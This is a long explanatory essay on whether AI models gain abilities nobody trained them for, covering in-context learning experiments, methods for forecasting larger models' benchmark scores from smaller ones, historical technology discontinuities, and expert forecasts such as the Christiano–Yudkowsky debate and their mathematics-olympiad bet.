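Learning a task from examples in the prompt is the most direct way for a model to do tasks it wasn't trained to do. Next-token training doesn't explicitly require this ability, and two controlled experiments suggest that it depends on how the training data is arranged.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight characters, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise all the labels. In some sequences, which the team calls bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could also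 copy the label from earlier in the sequence.

The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four examples of each and labels assigned at random, so the network could not answer from memory and guessing would score 50%. Networks did better when more of their training sequences had been bursty and when training had included more different characters. Both conditions were necessary. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, and rotating and flipping them to make 12,800 helped further. Giving the same character several possible labels and using varied drawings of it also helped. All of these changes make memorising harder or make looking back at earlier examples in the sequence more useful.

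Text has the same properties. An unusual surname may be absent from most of the web but appear ten times in one article. A word such as "bank" can mean different things in different articles but usually keeps one meaning within an article. Generalist's untested explanation for GEN-1.5 follows the same reasoning in proposing that physical activities are also unevenly distributed and clustered.

Networks that learned from examples generally became worse at remembering labels, and some lost the ability to learn from examples as training went on. A language model needs both abilities. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. The best balance came when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common appeared twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. Words in many languages follow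 roughly this pattern. The network's design also mattered, since recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, could not learn from examples even with the same data and number of parameters.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a network must see before it can do new ones. Each of their tasks was a hidden rule for turning eight numbers into one:

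y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The eight weights w define the task. The prompt contained up to 16 examples that followed the same rule, and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. The team trained networks with the GPT-2 design on different numbers of tasks and tested them on tasks with new values of w.

Two strategies work well for this exercise, and the researchers could calculate the predictions of both. One is to remember all the training tasks and average them, favouring those that best fit the examples. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks but often fails on new ones. The other is to work out the weights from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can handle any task of this type. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they used the first strategy. With more tasks, their predictions moved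 towards those of ridge regression.

The change became sharp when the team varied the number of examples per task. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples made a network rely more on the remembered tasks, which could harm its performance on new ones, while above the threshold they brought it closer to the general method and could improve that performance.

Networks above the threshold did slightly worse on their training tasks than they would have by memorising them all. As with Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics, a useful ability came from falling short of the training goal. Adding layers or making them wider raised the threshold, which complicates the idea that size alone produces such abilities. A larger network can memorise more tasks, so it may need more variety before it stops memorising them. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold considerably.

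Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally new" and argue that the result contradicts a common theory, in which a model uses the examples only to identify a task from pretraining. That seems right within their experiment, but all the new tasks had the same form as the old ones, with different numbers. The experiment is therefore closer to learning the meaning of a drum sound in the speech tests than to learning translation from text. Neither experiment explains how a model could learn a task of an entirely different form.

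### Judging a claim when the training data is secret

Even when outsiders can't search a model's training data for a task, the following steps can narrow down the possibilities.

1. Write down what is supposed to be new. A good song from a music generator is a new sample, and a film clip of an astronaut riding a snail is a new combination. Neither is an untaught task.

2. Look for the task in public data and in the developer's own reports. Udandarao and colleagues found that the frequencies of concepts in four public collections were closely related, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so a public collection gives some idea of what a secret one contains. Finding the task with its answers weakens the claim considerably, but failing to find it proves little, because a developer may have bought or made data for the purpose.

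3. Invent a rule that goes against habit, and don't publish it before the test. Veo 3, for example, could face mazes in which the circle may move only through the black areas. If it keeps to the white paths, it is probably reproducing familiar mazes.

4. Take away anything else that could supply the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall only because the prompt told it to, so the prompt should not describe the outcome. If a language model rewrites the prompts, test it alone. If the prompt contains examples, repeat the test without them and with examples of the wrong task.

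5. Move the test away from familiar cases in small steps, using slower objects, rarer animals or longer sequences. A gradual loss of accuracy is compatible with a real but limited ability. Errors that turn into common cases, like the slow balls that sped up, point to copying.

6. Decide on the scoring beforehand, count every attempt, and compare the score with guessing and with a simpler system.

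7. Claim only as much as the results allow. Success with an invented rule, after the other sources of help are gone, is good evidence that the model can do something nobody taught it. Success only at tasks that are common on the web leaves the question open. The model may have learned the task from incidental examples, as GPT-3 learned to translate, or from thousands of exercises that the developer wrote for it, and the output alone can't tell an outsider which.

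## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

A gain counts as sudden only if it lies above the trend through earlier models, so a forecast made from smaller models is also a test for a jump. If the forecast was right, the gain wasn't sudden, even if it looked surprising. Developers also want such forecasts because a large training run is expensive and could produce a model with dangerous abilities. They can predict a planned model's loss fairly well, but its test scores are much harder to predict.

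### From scale to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer trains several small models in the same way and fits a power law with a floor to their losses. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

loss = h + c / C^γ

C is the computation used in training, h is the floor, and c and γ are positive constants. Once these constants are fitted, the formula gives a predicted loss for a much larger C.

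The second step converts loss into a test score. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the level of guessing, then steep, then flat again near the maximum:

score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep it is. Suppose g is 25%, m is 95%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10. A model with a loss of 2.5 then scores 25.5%, one with a loss of 2.2 scores 33%, and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 87%.

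Fitting this second curve takes little compute because a single training run passes through many values of the loss, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out. That paper fitted curves from loss to score for 14 benchmarks with low error and used them to choose a mixture of training data.

Each step can fail. The power law holds only while the design, data and training method stay the same, and an error in the estimated floor matters more as the loss gets closer to the floor. The S-curve can't be fitted reliably when all the small models still score near chance. In the example, models with losses above 2.5 all score near 25%, and a huge range of values for L₀ and k would fit those scores. Even with the right curve, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss near the midpoint could put the score anywhere from 44% to 76%.

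The S-curve also assumes that loss determines the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on tasks. The largest protein models got worse at scoring mutations as their loss fell.

### Extending GPT-3's curves

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) applied this reasoning to the eight GPT-3 models. Finnveden plotted their scores against loss instead of size because Brown's team had trained all eight on the same amount of text. That was more than the small models could use efficiently, which made them unusually good for their size, so plotting against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each one so that 0 meant guessing and 1 the best score he thought possible. He then extrapolated the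 results with both straight lines and S-curves.

GPT-3's average score fit the trend from the smaller models. The average still rose faster at the largest sizes, but this acceleration was much weaker when every category counted equally, because arithmetic alone supplied ten benchmarks. Finnveden estimated that nearly perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more.

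Google's PaLM allowed a first check in 2022. Training it on 780 billion tokens took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3. Google did not report a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and data. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he found that PaLM's average performance was right on trend. It scored above trend on SuperGLUE, on trend in common sense and reading, and below trend in factual questions, pronoun puzzles and sentence completion. He put little weight on the average because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He also noted that PaLM had benefited from two more years of research, so a result on trend could count as slightly disappointing.

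The forecast was therefore accurate on average, but too high for some categories and too low for others. It was least useful for the abilities that had made GPT-3 look like a leap, such as arithmetic and the letter puzzles. Finnveden didn't extend straight lines through those scores because they stayed flat and then rose sharply. He suspected that these tasks are narrow and become easy once a model has learned the right method. If so, sudden gains are more likely in single skills than across a broad range of tasks, and GPT-3's broad improvement was easier to predict than its jumps in particular skills.

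### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

A score of zero can hide steady progress. Suppose a model's success rate on a task rises in proportion to its training computation, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A developer who gives each model 100 questions, with one attempt at each, will probably see the weakest model score zero. A developer who allows each model 100,000 attempts in total can expect about 10 successes from the weakest model and 1,000 from the strongest, enough to measure the improvement.

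| Computation | Success rate | Chance of any right answer on 100 questions | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.01% | 1% | 10 |
| 10× | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 100× | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |

The first developer will most likely see zero, zero and then one right answer, and may conclude that the ability has just appeared. The second developer can see the trend from the start, although the earliest estimate rests on only ten successes and could easily be off by a third.

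*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle in a method called *PassUntil*. The method samples a model's answers to a question until one or two are right, then calculates the success rate as right answers divided by attempts. It stops after about 100,000 attempts if the model hasn't succeeded.

To extend the trend, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law towards zero. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives

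success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters. The negative logarithm of the success rate then falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in size.

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of formula. In the example above, if success rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches 10% at 1,000 times the starting computation and 100% at 10,000 times. A curve of Hu's type through the same two endpoints (with computation in place of N) gives only about 4% and 10%. The curves also differ midway between the endpoints, at 0.1% and 0.15%, but a developer would need tens of thousands of attempts to tell which was right.

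Hu's team trained one series of models on computer code and another on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. In one version, they fitted a single curve to the whole test. In the other, they fitted a curve to each question and used the loss to help with questions that small models almost never solved.

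| Task | Actual success rate | Error, one curve per test | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, series 1 | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, series 2 | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Working out dates, series 2 | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Naming films from emojis, series 2 | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

These errors are percentages of the actual rate. The paper's abstract gives only the smallest of the four, 0.05%, which was probably partly luck. Even the 19% error is impressive, because the actual rate was a quarter of a percent and an ordinary test would hardly have detected the ability. But the extrapolation was short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much computation.

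Some abilities did not follow the formula. Eight tasks asked models to pick up deliberately unnatural patterns from examples. Performance on five of them improved faster and faster as the models grew. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable results. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network contains more than one mechanism for the same task, and that a small model relies on one that improves slowly until, at some size, a different one overtakes it. They show that having several steps in a task would not explain the acceleration, because the hardest step would eventually limit performance on the whole task and slow the improvement.

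They tested this only by checking that such a curve fits the scores. If they are right, a small model's successes would come mostly from the first mechanism, and a forecast based on them would miss the second, no matter how many attempts the model was given.

### Fine-tuning to bring the threshold forward

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also works on these tests. It relies on fine-tuned models starting to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so earlier in training or at a smaller size, than models that are only given a few examples in the prompt.

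They describe the start of an ability with a simple bent line:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

The score stays at B until the loss falls below the threshold E, and then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning on more examples moves E towards weaker models. Snell's team fine-tuned many saved stages of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

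The models came from the OpenLLaMA family. On each of four tests, the 3-billion-parameter versions scored at or near chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions scored above chance by the end of training. The predicted thresholds were all within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the more advanced stages of the small model to test how far ahead the method could predict.

| Test | Furthest successful forecast |
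|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times the computation |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

On the maths problems, one forecast just missed the 0.1 limit although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded, so the ranges are approximate. The method aims to predict only when an ability will start to show, which for many decisions is more useful than knowing how good the model will be at it later.

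Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check at the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a hard collection. Using results from fine-tuned versions of these models, the team predicted that a model trained the same way would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

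Hu and colleagues compare their own range with the extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which was 1,000-fold, though their paper gives it as 10,000-fold. OpenAI was predicting abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree, which is a much easier problem. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

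### Borrowing other people's models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, so Ruan and colleagues used 77 public ones from 21 families, including LLaMA, Qwen and the code model StarCoder. The families differ widely in how much ability they gain from the same amount of computation, so a single curve against computation would not fit them all. The researchers looked for a better measure of progress, using the models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

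Three combined measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. Within a family, the general measure rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. Ruan's team then predicted harder tasks with

log(error / (1 − error)) = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a

where error is the share of answers that are wrong, S₁ to S₃ are the three measures, and the other letters are constants. This is another S-curve, with measured ability in place of loss.

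Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict several abilities usually called emergent using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep parts of smooth curves, which suggests that some of them came from plotting too few models.

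The GPT-4 prediction was only partly a forecast, because it used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. For a model that does not exist yet, the developer has to predict those scores first. The method also has to be fitted to some models that already succeed at the task. A developer can therefore use it to predict when a particular model family will catch up with the best models elsewhere, but not when an ability that no model has yet will appear.

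### Why many scores still resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are surprisingly hard to predict, even with data from many models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step where predictability is lost in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a probability into a score.

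On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability the model assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation on about 90% of the questions. Once the scoring software compared that probability with those of the other options, only about 40% of the questions still had such a strong correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

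Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. A forecast of the right answer's probability would be the same in both cases, and the resulting errors do not cancel out over many questions.

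The study also qualifies Schaeffer's earlier argument about harsh scoring. The Brier score, one of the smoother measures he had recommended, was at least as hard to predict as the probability of the right answer among the options, so a measure can make a jump look smooth without making it predictable. The team suggests predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but these probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right option was the same.

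In a broader survey, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) conclude that "more often than not" no predictable law connects loss with task scores, even when the training and validation data stay the same. Some scores rise and fall, some show no trend, and others jump suddenly. Changing the training data, the text used to measure loss or the task can also change the law, so a curve that predicts scores in one laboratory may fail in another. Lourie's team reused models from only two earlier studies, and they acknowledge that better measurement may solve part of the problem.

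*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a single formula with a network trained to predict how scores develop from the accuracy so far and the loss on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. This is a clear improvement for scores that have begun to change, but weaker evidence about abilities that have yet to appear, because the network relies partly on earlier scores.

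### Giving the small models hints

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report the longest successful extrapolation among these studies. They made a task easier by degrees instead of training small models for it. In one version, the prompt contained the first part of a worked solution, and in another, the solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model chose.

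Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that failed almost completely without it. The team fitted one S-curve to scale and help together:

score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^−(a × S + b × H + d))

S is the logarithm of computation, H is the amount of help, and the other letters are constants. The full formula also includes a minimum score. If b is twice a, for example, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as using ten times as much computation. With H set to zero, the formula predicts a larger model's score without help.

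They tested the method on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest used about a third as much computation as GPT-3 and solved 25.9% of the GSM8K maths problems. The version of the method with the stronger model predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. An ordinary S-curve's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the team added models with a tenth of the largest one's computation.

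Hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished commercial models, on three benchmarks. In one extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen models predicted that a larger one would solve nearly every competition maths problem, but it solved 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The forecast's accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes, but 10.2 with only the original run at each size. Zhao's team had found that small networks of the same size can differ greatly by chance, which also affects a forecast based on one run per size.

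All of these forecasts were for models that already existed, and Delphi was the only family trained as a proper series. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, so it suits abilities that people or stronger models already have. These include most of the abilities that surprised people in GPT-3.

These methods come from work on language models. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a precedent outside language, a 2021 study by Jones on board games, which found that performance followed the same S-curve on boards of different sizes, only shifted. A smaller board makes the task easier, as a hint does. In music, Qu's team predicted the loss of their two largest models from three smaller ones, which is only the first of the two steps. Mazes would be a natural place to try the second step in video, since software can check every move and a researcher can make the maze smaller or draw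 part of the route. The test would need a family of video models in several sizes, which Google has not published for Veo.

### Safety tests planned before training

Hu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, on how a model's loss can be predictable even when its abilities are not. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how much a new model's loss will fall without knowing which dangerous tasks it will be able to do. Snell and colleagues list deception, help with biological weapons and writing malicious software among the abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for.

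A score of zero on a small test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 100 questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. More attempts would give a better estimate, but this is practical only when each attempt is cheap and software can check the result. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million to $500 million. Hints, such as starting the model partway through a successful attack, could make these tests much cheaper, but the team has not tried this.

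Fine-tuning has a different drawback, because the developer has to train a model to do what it hopes to prevent. The method also predicts the abilities only of models that use two to four times more computation. If the next model will use ten times more computation than the last, no single forecast of this kind covers the whole run. The developer would do better to repeat the tests during training, for example each time the computation has doubled, and to decide beforehand which result would make it stop the run.

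Every method here also requires somebody to choose a task first. None of them would have led OpenAI in 2019 to check whether its next model could remove random symbols from words. A developer can forecast performance on the tasks it chooses, now sometimes with small errors, but a GPT-3-style jump also includes abilities that nobody thought to forecast.

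## Forecasting where and when the next jump will come

The forecasts in the last section started from a series of similar models and a chosen task. Neither is available for forecasting whether music will make a GPT-3-style jump, because the model that makes the jump may use a new method and nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. A forecast for a whole field has to use cruder evidence, mainly how often technologies have jumped before and what similar fields looked like shortly before they jumped.

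### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a small research group, examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives, for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the new record came 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

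Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. The bomb released as much energy per kilogram as the earlier trend would have reached in about 7,000 years. Many of the trends cover centuries, so the average rate was one such jump per trend every thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends it thought might contain jumps.

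*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, tries to avoid this bias. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps, and judged from a quick reading that 12 of them (24%) had a big one. He guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology appeared, or after 1750 for older technologies. His selection is less biased, but his results depend more on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

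GPT-3 would not count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a lead of at least ten years over the previous trend. In a 2021 online debate, one participant plotted language models' scores on a standard text-prediction test and estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead. AI Impacts found no jumps in either of its two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, although it had only two years of earlier data for image recognition. The historical rates are therefore for much larger and rarer events than what people mean by a "GPT-3 moment".

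The choice of measure and trend line matters in this history too. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that was already bending upwards.

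*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Long-range missiles caused another jump in 1957, and Grace thinks an attentive observer could have predicted it. An unpowered missile must start at around 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, so the speed record had to jump as soon as missiles had the range.

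General-purpose models may have made a jump in robot control recently. GPT-6 Astra briefly led one robot benchmark about two months after such models had been far behind a specialised model on another. Someone who followed only specialised robot models would have had no warning. The same could happen in music, so forecasters should watch what general-purpose models can do with sound as well as following song generators.

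Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is often the start of a faster trend.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on GPT-3

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who research the risks of advanced AI, have argued for years about whether progress is smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes both positions. They mainly debated how suddenly AI would transform the world, but they used GPT-3 and other past cases as evidence.

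Christiano expects mostly continuous progress. If a laboratory can build something impressive this year, he argues, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version last year. Companies search hard for ways to make their products more useful, so they usually find large, easy improvements soon. This argument is weaker in fields where little money has been spent. A field with a few part-time programmers can leap forward when a large company enters it, which is roughly how he explains DeepMind's success at the board game Go. Christiano still gave about a one in three chance that the transition to very powerful AI would be fast.

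Yudkowsky thinks progress can be smooth on some graph and still take everyone by surprise, because a small change in a cause can have an enormous effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

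To support their views, Christiano cited ships and chess programs, and Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. According to the blog's summary, there are so many possible comparisons that a debater can find one to support any conclusion.

Both also thought GPT-3 supported their views. Christiano said it was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, since existing trends had continued when sceptics thought they would break. Yudkowsky pointed to the many abilities that seemed to arrive together between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and objected that it is easy to call something unsurprising afterwards. Gwern Branwen agreed with him on this point and asked whether anyone had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model size. Nobody in the discussion could name such a forecast.

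Branwen explains the smooth curve for text prediction as an average of hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, each of which jumps from useless to perfect at a particular model size, and every doubling in size brings ten of these jumps. The average then rises steadily, by ten points per doubling. A forecaster could predict the next average perfectly without knowing which ten skills the model would gain.

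The example also shows how a broad jump can come from a smooth trend. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so a model scaled up that much would gain about 66 skills on this imaginary test in one release. If the developers had released a model at every doubling, the public would have seen six or seven modest improvements. Big steps in spending are therefore worth watching for, and so is a single missing ability that holds back many tasks, as the lack of intelligible speech may have held back all four of MiMo-Audio's scores.

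Another participant in the debate found it suspicious that the supposedly sudden abilities were always hard to measure, and asked for a measurable one to bet on. The request was fair, though GPT-3 had already shown some in its scores on arithmetic and symbol puzzles. Those scores fit Branwen's account, while the benchmark averages fit Christiano's.

In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace says that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, and that a jump during a single system's training matters only if it leads to that. By her definition, the rise in MiMo-Audio's scores partway through training would count only if the finished model was far ahead of earlier speech models. The finished model was far ahead on spoken exam questions, but nobody has plotted a longer trend.

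### A bet on mathematics

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question on which their probabilities differed. It was whether, by the end of 2025, an AI system would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16%. Christiano began at 4%, then raised his forecast to 8% after looking through ten years of problems. He gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the contests through 2025. Christiano later recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. At the time of the original exchange, forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8% to a stricter version of the challenge, with a median date of 2039.

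In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both expected the medal not to happen. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is weak evidence about whose view of progress is right. If the chance of gold was 16% on his view and 8% on Christiano's, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of two thirds.

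The medal doesn't prove that there was a jump, either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models could have missed the medal. Christiano had noticed this source of luck when he went through past exams, so he made a separate forecast for the hardest problem.

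### Possible early signs

In these cases, four things sometimes came before a model gained abilities it had not been taught, but each has also appeared without being followed by such a gain.

| Sign | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model has weak untaught abilities | GPT-2 translated badly a year before GPT-3 translated fairly well | Medium-sized ESM-2 models could score mutations, but the largest ones did it worse |
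| Adapting a model to a new task gets cheaper | Generalist's robot model needed fewer and fewer training steps, then none | A little extra training taught Google's image editor the directions of surfaces, but editors still failed at this from a prompt |
| Varied training data increases greatly | MiMo-Audio trained on ten times more speech than any earlier open model | A protein database gained a billion sequences between 2018 and 2021, while the mutation scores of models trained on it fell |
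| One prompt format covers many tasks | GPT-3 took every task as text, and Veo 3 took a picture and an instruction | Evo 2 accepts any stretch of DNA, but its main tested use is still scoring changes |

Weak abilities in the previous model are the most direct sign of a coming jump, but they don't help much with dates. In 2021, DALL-E could sometimes turn a photograph of a cat into a sketch, but dependable image editors came years later. The sign can also be missing. For example, the GPT-3 model closest in size to GPT-2 got fewer than one in a hundred three-digit sums right. Testers who allow only a few attempts will miss some weak abilities.

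The amount of training a model needs for a new task is more useful for predicting timing because it can fall towards zero. A robotics researcher who had watched Generalist's figure fall would have had good reason to test a model on a new task without training it for that task. But the evidence is a single company's account of its own model, published after the fact. Most developers don't report how much training a new task needs, so outsiders can't follow the trend.

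More data seems to help mainly when it is more varied. In the small controlled experiments, networks could handle new tasks only after training on enough different ones. The new protein sequences added less variety as they increasingly resembled those already in the database. A jump doesn't always require more data, though, because all eight GPT-3 models learned from the same text and only the larger ones could add.

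A common prompt format helps more in guessing where a jump could happen than when, since GPT-2 already had the same format as GPT-3. In a field without a common format, a model might have untaught abilities that users couldn't discover. This happened with Image GPT, where researchers needed a classifier to detect what it had learned about objects.

It is easy to find such signs after a jump, and a fair test would also count the times they led nowhere. The number that matters is

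likelihood ratio = share of jumps that had the sign / share of other cases that had it

If a sign came before 80% of jumps but was also present in 80% of the fields that didn't jump, the ratio of the two percentages is 1 and the sign is useless for forecasting. If it was present in only 20% of those fields, the ratio is 4. Nobody has collected these figures for generative models, so any ratio is a guess.

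### What forecasters expect in 2026

The best-known forecasts cover AI as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

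Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The questions define general AI differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree about progress. Neither forecast would settle whether a particular field will have a GPT-3-style jump, since AI could reach these milestones gradually.

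The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, earlier forecasts of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson were close on company spending and the price of computation, but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. Those improvements ran at 200% a year. A music forecast could fail in the same way if a new method of training on sound mattered more than the number of recordings.

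A single result can change a roboticist's forecast by years. After seeing Astra, Wang Xingxing of Unitree cut his estimate of the time to a breakthrough from as much as ten years to one or two. His forecast is easier to check than most because he set numerical thresholds for the breakthrough.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general-purpose models, has been much steadier. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year, so Astra was close to the trend. Yet Astra was far better than Anthropic's Fable 5 at controlling a robot arm in Robocurve's test. As Branwen's argument would lead us to expect, there was a large step in one skill with hardly any effect on the average.

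Even this smooth trend has changed slope. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of roughly 8. A forecast that extended the older trend from that month would now be about 17 points too low, which is the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

### An illustrative forecast for music

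Music is a good worked example because no music model has yet shown a wide range of abilities it was not taught. The numbers below illustrate a method. Several are guesses, and a reader could reasonably replace any of them.

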